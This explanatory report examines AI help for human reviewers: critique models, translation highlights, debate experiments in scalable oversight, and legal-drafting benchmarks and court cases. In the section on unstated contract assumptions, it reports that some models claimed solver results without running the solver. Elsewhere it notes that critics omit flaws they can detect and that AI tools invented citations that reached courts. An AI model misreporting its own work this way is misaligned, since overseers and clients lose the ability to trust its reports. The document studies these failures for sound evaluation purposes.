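| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Reviewers' criticisms were almost as accurate with help as without it, but they wrote more of them, so the number of invalid criticisms rose by about 70%. Even with help, they missed more than half of the deliberate flaws in texts that most people could read in about ten minutes.

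A model may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the best of several summaries. In one, the model estimated directly whether each summary contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote critiques and people judged how severe the flaws were. The direct estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A reviewer should therefore also ask the model for an overall rating of each passage, and read closely any that it rates as poor without being able to explain why.

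McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and the researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, on rated critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than unaided contractors. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

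The developers could adjust how thorough the critic was. The program generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest score:

score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. Someone checking a contract's payment terms might choose a large bonus, because missing an error would be much worse than spending a few minutes dismissing false alarms.

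McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that was not filtered this way.

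These critiques are useful only if checking one is easier than finding the error unaided. Checking is usually easier if the critique points to a specific line or sentence. But if a critique of a book summary says that nothing in the novel shows a character's admiration for a rival, the reviewer may have to read the novel to confirm it.

One proposed solution is recursive critique, in which another model criticizes the critique. If that model finds a scene in chapter 22 that shows admiration, the reviewer only has to read that scene. If it finds none, the reviewer has somewhat more reason to believe the original critique, but both models may have missed the same scene. McAleese and colleagues tested only a single round of critique and say they don't know when another round would be appropriate.

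### Highlights for translation reviewers

A model can help people check translations by highlighting words that may be wrong. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators review English-to-German translations with and without highlights from a checker based on GPT-4. The reviewers could delete, change or add highlights before scoring each segment.

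| Per segment | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

The checker alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the increase came from highlights that the reviewers kept. The experiment doesn't show how many of these highlights marked real errors. Two reviewers' scores for the same segment also correlated more strongly when they saw highlights (0.53 instead of 0.38). Both reviewers may have noticed more of the real errors, or both may have followed the same suggestions.

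Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that the time per marked error fell by more than half, from 71 to 31 seconds. It fell mostly because there were more marks. The time per segment fell by only 10%, which would save about a day and a half on a translation that takes three weeks to revise.

Skipping segments without highlights could save more. The checker found nothing in 24% of segments, and reviewers added no errors to 88% of those. When the researchers gave a perfect score to every segment that reviewers had left unmarked, the ranking of the 13 sets of translations changed for only one pair. That is good evidence for skipping segments without highlights when comparing translation systems, but not when correcting a text. If the reviewers were right, 12% of the skipped segments contained at least one error, so in a translation of 6,000 segments, about 170 segments with errors would go unread.

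The segments in this trial averaged 18 words, and the method may not work as well on longer ones. Almaghout and colleagues used data with mostly long segments to measure how well annotators agreed about which segments had no errors. The F1 score was only 0.10 between people and at most 0.15 between a person and a model. Reviewers have many more chances to disagree about a minor error in a paragraph, so few paragraphs are clearly safe to skip.

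AI help may also bias reviewers towards some texts. The checker ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first, and so did the reviewers who saw the checker's highlights. Zouhar and colleagues took this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model as the checker.

### Debate about a text the judge hasn't read

In a debate, two people or models defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, debaters do best by telling the truth, even if the judge couldn't have worked out the answer alone.

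Most tests with human judges have used reading questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The first ones failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelancers who had read a story wrote a short argument for a right or a wrong answer and picked quotations to support it. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't help.

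The researchers suspected that debate needs rebuttals, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had other writers respond to the original arguments. Judges now had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer, but they still did no better than judges who saw only the story and quotations.

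In both experiments, judges had some access to the story. Michael and colleagues showed judges none of it except quotations that the debaters chose. Software confirmed that the quotations were exact, so debaters could mislead by quoting selectively but couldn't invent quotations. Judges could ask questions and request more rounds. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team.

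For comparison, other judges dealt with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Researchers call this consultancy. The table shows how often judges were correct in this experiment and the earlier one with rebuttals.

| Who wrote the arguments | Judge's access to the story | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 75% (quotations only) | 72% |
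| Skilled human debaters | Quotations only | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% (single adviser) | 78% |

Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, yet came within about nine percentage points of the highest accuracy the researchers thought possible. This is the best evidence that debate could help someone who hasn't read a book to check a summary of it. But the study had only 19 participants, and the consultancy sessions began months after the debates, so practice and changes in who took part may explain some of the difference between the two. A consultant who is wrong half the time is also much less reliable than current models usually are on such questions.

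The judges did less well at estimating how sure they should be. They had to state probabilities, which the researchers scored as follows:

score = log2(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds requested

A judge who immediately says 50% scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure scores about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would therefore have scored better by saying 50% at the start, even though they chose the right answer 74% of the time. The deduction for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 points of this, and the rest came mainly from confident mistakes.

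GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotations it had already used and rarely engaging with its opponent's arguments. Models trained to debate do better. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered 65.7% of hard questions correctly after a debate, 56.7% after hearing from one consultant, and 62.0% after hearing from two. More than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant may therefore have come from hearing a second adviser.

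Whether the judge can see the source also seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two other studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped more when the judge could not read the story than when the judge could. Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. One explanation is that debate helps mainly by pointing the judge to relevant passages. That would make it more useful for book summaries than for translations, where the reviewer can easily find the matching source sentence.

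### Critics for weak judges, and advisers who cooperate

Elasky and colleagues then tested a format closer to reviewing. One model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution. Because the critic can agree, it doesn't have to invent a flaw in a correct solution.

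The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than when they heard only from the model that had written the solution, and they did not reject many more correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two also checked the solutions much less often once a critic was involved, and relied on its opinion instead of verifying it. Five combinations are too few to show which of these explains why the critic didn't help, or to rule out that stronger models simply did better at everything.

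Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same is true with human reviewers, a client could replace the debate with a single independent critique, which would take much less time to read. Before relying on a critic, the client could test it on a few dozen passages with known errors to see whether it detects them better than the reviewer does.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models collaborate instead of debating. When two models gave different answers to a question, they looked for the point on which they disagreed, called the crux, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judged the result. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

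The paper's analysis shows how this can help a weak judge. If the judge almost always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, then

judge's accuracy ≈ P(advisers agree on the right answer) + q × P(advisers still disagree)

Here P is the probability of each outcome, and q is how often the judge picks correctly between two competing answers. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 55% of the time, agree on a wrong one 30% of the time and keep disagreeing the other 15%. A judge who can only guess between competing answers would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in a standard debate, where the advisers never agree.

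But in this example the judge would also accept a wrong answer 30% of the time because both advisers supported it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest and competent, and their method only starts if the advisers disagree. It therefore offers little protection if both misread a novel in the same way. The method seems most useful for resolving disputes between two automatic checkers, provided that someone also reads a sample of the passages on which the checkers agree.

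### From choosing an answer to finding errors

In most debate experiments, the judge receives a question and two answers, and knows that one of them is right. Someone reviewing a book summary isn't given answers to choose between, and first has to find which claims are doubtful.

One way to check a whole output is to hold a debate about every claim in it. The sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,000 words, which takes just over four minutes to read. The summaries in *FABLES* had about 24 claims each, so reading a debate on every claim in a summary would take around an hour and 40 minutes, compared with seven hours to read a typical book. Reading a debate on every segment of a 6,000-segment translation would take about 420 hours, 30 times as long as reading the source and the translation.

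Even for the summary, the judge's verdicts would be less useful than 84% accuracy suggests. In the experiment, each answer was equally likely to be right, but most claims in a good summary are faithful. If 2 of the 24 claims are unfaithful and the judge assesses 84% of each kind correctly, the judge will reject about 1.7 unfaithful claims and 3.5 faithful ones, so about two out of three rejections would be wrong. A judge who knows that most claims are faithful could demand stronger evidence before rejecting one, but would then miss more errors.

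The trials of critiques and highlights come closer to real reviewing, because people had to find errors without a list of candidates. They provide reasonable evidence that such help lets people find more errors in summaries, code and translations. However, the summaries were at most a paragraph long, the code was mostly short, and the translation segments averaged 18 words. McAleese and colleagues note that they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. Such bugs are comparable to contradictory clauses in a contract, or to a gradual change in a character that a summary gets wrong.

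The book study used much longer texts, but it tested a way of training a summarizer, not whether help makes people better at finding errors. Researchers could test that more directly by planting errors in summaries of recent novels, including omissions and mistakes about how events in different chapters connect. Reviewers who hadn't read the books would check the summaries with a critic, with a debate or with no help, for the same length of time. The researchers could then measure detection and false alarm rates, and have readers who know the books judge any other errors the reviewers reported.

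For now, it makes sense to combine critique and debate. A critic can search the whole text for possible errors, with separate instructions to look for omissions. A second model can then argue against each criticism, and the reviewer can check the passages they disagree about. This requires far fewer debates than holding one for every claim. But the process can catch only the errors that the critic raises, because the second model and the reviewer don't look for others.

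### When reviewers trust the help too much

Reviewers can trust an AI helper too much by accepting its false alarms or by neglecting the text it doesn't flag. In earlier experiments, some reviewers kept randomly placed error marks, and freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions rejected 15 of 36 faithful story summaries. Saunders and colleagues' reviewers did better, since the share of their criticisms that were valid barely fell with AI help.

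Zouhar and colleagues tested whether highlights lead people to neglect the rest of the text. They planted nonsense words in some translations, as the *Error Span Annotation* study had, and left them unhighlighted. Reviewers who saw highlights elsewhere marked 71% of these errors, while reviewers who saw no highlights marked 56%. So the highlights didn't stop people from reading the rest, at least when the segments were short and the errors were obvious. A fluent mistranslation in an unhighlighted paragraph would be a harder test.

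However, reviewers with highlights scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without highlights.

Reviewers' trust didn't seem to grow during the task either, as they made about as many changes to the highlights at the end as at the beginning. They kept only 73% of the highlights in documents just after one where the checker had missed a planted error, compared with 84% in those just before. Planting a few obvious errors could therefore make reviewers more skeptical as well as measure their attention, though it might also lead them to reject correct highlights.

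Help can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how people with mainstream or skeptical views judged COVID-19 claims. Among those with mainstream views who were wrong before and after help, one-sided advice raised confidence by 20.0%, while a debate raised it by 9.9%. Even in Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. So a reviewer's confidence after talking to a model is a poor guide to which passages can go unchecked.

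## Tests and court records of AI legal drafting

A contract has several sources, so a reviewer has to make four checks. Suppose a client is buying machines for $1 million and tells its lawyer that the supplier must pay a penalty of 10% of the price if it delivers late. The resulting clause could fail any of these checks.

| Check the draft against | What the reviewer needs | How the penalty clause could fail |
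|---|---|---|
| The instructions or agreed terms | The emails and term sheet | It says 9% |
| The template | The client's standard contract | It drops the template's five-day grace period |
| Its own clauses | The whole draft | Another clause caps everything the supplier can owe at 5% of the price |
| Outside law | Knowledge of the governing law | A court refuses to enforce it |

A draft that says 10%, keeps the grace period and conflicts with no other clause passes the first three checks, but a court may still refuse to enforce it. If New York law governs the contract and a delay would probably cost the buyer only a few thousand dollars, the court may treat the $100,000 as a punishment instead of an estimate of the loss. The client would then have to prove its actual loss, even though the lawyer followed the instructions exactly.

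### Short drafting tasks

In September 2025 LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. According to LawNext, practicing attorneys contributed 30 drafting tasks, and the researchers assessed 450 outputs. To count as reliable, a draft had to be factually accurate and legally adequate. The researchers judged this using both automatic scoring against preset criteria and expert review.

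The lawyers' first drafts were reliable in 56.7% of cases. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, and the best lawyer 70%.

The 73.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest score among 13 tools and represents only 22 reliable drafts out of 30. The tools averaged 57%, about the same as the lawyers. If every tool had a 57% chance on every task, luck alone would typically give the best one about 72% and the worst about 42%, close to the actual range of 44% to 73.3%. Some of the differences are probably real, because luck produces smaller differences when some tasks are easy or hard for every tool, but 30 tasks are too few to rank the tools. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* notes that some companies withdrew or stayed anonymous. If companies with poor results were more likely to withdraw, the average overstates how well the tools perform.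 Lawyers who used AI scored 61.5%, slightly better than the average for either lawyers or tools alone.

The individual tasks show more about which checks each side fails. All the tools copied a 10% penalty correctly, while one lawyer wrote 9%. But in a task that combined a template, a term sheet and emails, only the lawyer got the full company details from a screenshot. On outside law, the tools built for lawyers added explicit warnings to 83% of drafts that carried high legal risk, general-purpose tools to 55%, and the lawyers to none. One of those drafts contained a penalty clause that might be unenforceable in New York. The lawyers may have seen the problem without writing it down, but a client could not have learned of it from their draft.

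The lawyers needed only about 13 minutes per task. If a contract consisted of ten parts as hard as these tasks, and the best tool's failures were independent, all ten parts would be reliable less than 5% of the time.

Results for longer work are scarce. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues) reports that there is little information on the performance of widely marketed legal AI tools. One of the closest tests from 2026 comes from a vendor, Thomson Reuters. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing the output of the company's own product on 50 complex tasks. The vendor has an interest in the result, sets the tasks and decides what to publish, so its test is a poor substitute for an independent test on complete agreements.

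### Scoring a clause by its worst error

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small, cheap models write 22 types of clause, such as confidentiality and termination. Each request targeted one of 34 ways in which a clause can fail. A panel of three models then scored every clause on nine aspects, including legal soundness, completeness and formal drafting quality, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation). The final score was the worst of the nine:

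final score = highest of the nine severity scores

If a clause scores 1 on eight aspects and 4 on legal soundness, its average of 1.3 makes it look almost ready to sign, even though a score of 4 means a lawyer should rewrite it. MQM averages have the same weakness in long texts.

Of 8,869 clauses, 24% were ready to use, 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% were rated level 4, meaning seriously flawed or possibly unenforceable. Only seven were rated level 5. A typical defective clause limited the provider's liability to the fees paid, with no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. Consumer contract clauses did worst, with 27% at level 4.

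These percentages shouldn't be taken as error rates for ordinary drafting, because the requests were designed to test known weak points, the models were small, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the panel's scores. Narayanan and Singh argue that averaging would have hidden serious defects, but they don't count how many clauses would have passed that way.

Under the worst-error rule, a single false alarm is enough to fail a clause. If the panel wrongly reports a serious problem on 5% of aspects, and these errors are independent, it will fail 37% of good clauses. The rule also doesn't distinguish well between whole contracts. At the rate in this study, a 20-clause contract would almost certainly contain at least one clause at level 4 or worse, so nearly every contract would get the same score. The rule works best for deciding which clauses a lawyer should read first.

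### Planted contradictions

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models check contracts rather than write them. It uses more than 7,500 versions of real American contracts, in which a model planted about 24,000 flaws by making terms vague, deleting necessary text, misusing defined terms, breaking cross-references or inserting direct contradictions. Roughly half of the flaws make the contract contradict itself (the third check), and the rest make it conflict with the law (the fourth).

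Four models then had to determine whether a contract contained any discrepancy. In the larger of two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92% of the contracts with planted flaws. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of those without planted flaws, so it answered yes almost every time. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real contracts contain mistakes that nobody planted.

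The models did worse when they had to explain a legal flaw. Even the best model named the violated law in less than 14% of cases. Other models graded the explanations at around 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A clear explanation that cites the wrong law may leave a lawyer worse off than a bare warning, because a lawyer given only the warning will at least look up the law.

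Three language-technology experts reviewed a quarter of the planted flaws and confirmed nearly 99% of those, with almost perfect agreement. But they were judging changes that someone had already pointed out, which is much easier than finding them. Lawyers reviewing documents unaided agree far less. The tested models were small or are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

### Bringing conflicting clauses together

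Two conflicting clauses may be forty pages apart. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts such clauses next to each other for a reviewer. It first links paragraphs if one refers to the other by number or if their meanings are similar. GPT-4.1 then uses the paragraphs and links to list possible conflicts, quoting the exact words. The reviewer marks each pair as a contradiction, a false alarm or a legitimate exception.

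The researchers planted five conflicts in each of four contracts and compared ContraVis with the same model reading the contract without links.

| Contract | Model alone: planted conflicts found | Model alone: other flags | ContraVis: planted conflicts found | ContraVis: other flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 55 pages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

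ContraVis found 15 of the 20 conflicts, and the model alone found 8. A reviewer would have had to judge the 28 possible conflicts ContraVis flagged, or seven per contract, which is far less work than rereading 55 pages for every possible clash. Some of the other 13 flags may have been real conflicts, though one lawyer who tried the tool noticed that it sometimes treated a rule and its exception as a contradiction.

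The test probably favors ContraVis. The researchers started from the paragraphs with the most links and had GPT-4.1 write each conflict using the linked paragraphs, so the conflicts were in the places the tool was most likely to check. A conflict between a liability cap and an indemnity would be harder to detect if the two clauses used different vocabulary and didn't refer to each other. Three lawyers from one Brazilian firm liked comparing passages side by side, but only one said they would use the tool in their own work.

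### Unstated assumptions

Checking a draft against the agreed terms means asking whether its wording implies what the parties agreed. Researchers often test models on this with ContractNLI, a collection of 607 confidentiality agreements in which people have labeled whether statements follow from the contract, contradict it or are neutral. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabeled 400 examples under a stricter rule, similar to the one Ding and colleagues used for summaries. A statement counts as following from the contract or contradicting it only if the contract's text alone settles the matter, and is otherwise neutral. The rule changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral, because many inferences that a lawyer would accept depend on something the contract doesn't say.

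One agreement allowed the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This clause limits use to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If the parties settled the purpose by email, the clause and a rule limiting use to purposes stated in the agreement permit different things, and a draft that replaces one with the other changes the deal.

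The strict rule can also exclude inferences that few lawyers would question. Another agreement covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", but Wang and colleagues labeled the statement that this may include spoken information as neutral. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, with a kappa of 0.63, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or was neutral. As with summaries, reviewers need a clear rule about which assumptions are acceptable.

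When the five tested models worked from the annotation guidelines alone, their most common error was to accept a statement that followed from the text only with an unstated assumption. Translating the text into formal logic and running a solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, made this error rarer for every model. But the models also rejected more statements that did follow, because the translation often left out something necessary. Some models reported solver results without running the solver, so anyone relying on such a check should ask for the solver's own output.

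Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most here. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open models on the original labels. The best was right 81.2% of the time but had an F1 score of only 0.44 on contradictions. Contradictions are rare in the collection, so missing many of them barely lowers accuracy.

### Filings that passed a firm's own review

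Most court records of AI errors concern briefs and motions, where the usual fault is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. These records are useful because some show which safeguards a firm had and where they failed.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow filed a motion on May 12, 2025. Three days later, the prisoner's side told the court that it and an earlier motion seemed to contain fabricated citations. A partner had used ChatGPT. Legal AI Governance notes that the firm's policy, adopted in 2023, required written approval and independent verification, but the lawyers hadn't followed it. The citations reached the court even though five lawyers had signed. The judge held three of them responsible but didn't sanction the firm, which she found had acted reasonably, according to ABA Journal's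 *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*.

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, apologized to a bankruptcy court for an emergency motion with invented citations. *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (Above the Law, 2026) quotes the apology. The lawyers hadn't followed the firm's AI policies, and its separate review of citations then missed the AI's errors along with others that people had probably made, so the weakness wasn't specific to AI. The opposing law firm found the invented citations, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Sullivan & Cromwell had to make roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents.

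A partial correction can make an error harder to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the judgment for it, but once the quotation marks are gone, a reader has to understand the judgment to know that the statement is wrong.

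### Why the count is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the main database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total therefore depends on how many faulty filings exist and how many of them courts notice:

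recorded cases = faulty filings × share that courts notice and the database captures

If that share is 50%, there have been about 4,700 faulty filings; if it is 1%, about 233,000. Nobody knows the share, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI. Charlotin's impression is that there aren't many cases, all things considered.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law, which are harder to discover. Recent figures may also be incomplete. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg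 Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin probably added some 200 older cases later.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents of AI hallucinations or fake citations. People or companies without a lawyer were involved in 64% of them, but Lee warns that this doesn't show who makes errors more often.

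Researchers can measure a hallucination rate if they choose the questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33% for AI legal research tools. Those rates are for the tools' answers to the test questions, before any lawyer had reviewed them.

### Why a wrong clause stays hidden

Courts find invented cases partly because they are the easiest legal errors to find.

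| Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Searching for its name |
| A false quotation from a real case | Searching the judgment for the words |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading and understanding the judgment |
| A clause that misstates the deal | Comparing it with private emails and term sheets |
| A clause that a court won't enforce | Legal research, or a lawsuit |

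Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes an ordinary citation check. A faulty contract clause is even harder to notice, because it usually cites nothing. Briefs are also generally public, and an opponent with every reason to find mistakes reads them within days. Most contracts are private, and the parties may not reread them after signing until something goes wrong.

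The error may then be very expensive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues mention *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute from long before language models. The contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission left the contractor liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee. If the project had gone well, nobody would have had reason to notice the missing waiver.

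Even when someone notices the mistake, it may never reach a court. The parties can correct it between themselves, settle, or go to private arbitration. A customer who discovers that the contract caps the supplier's liability at 24 months' fees, when the parties had agreed on 12, has little reason to mention it.
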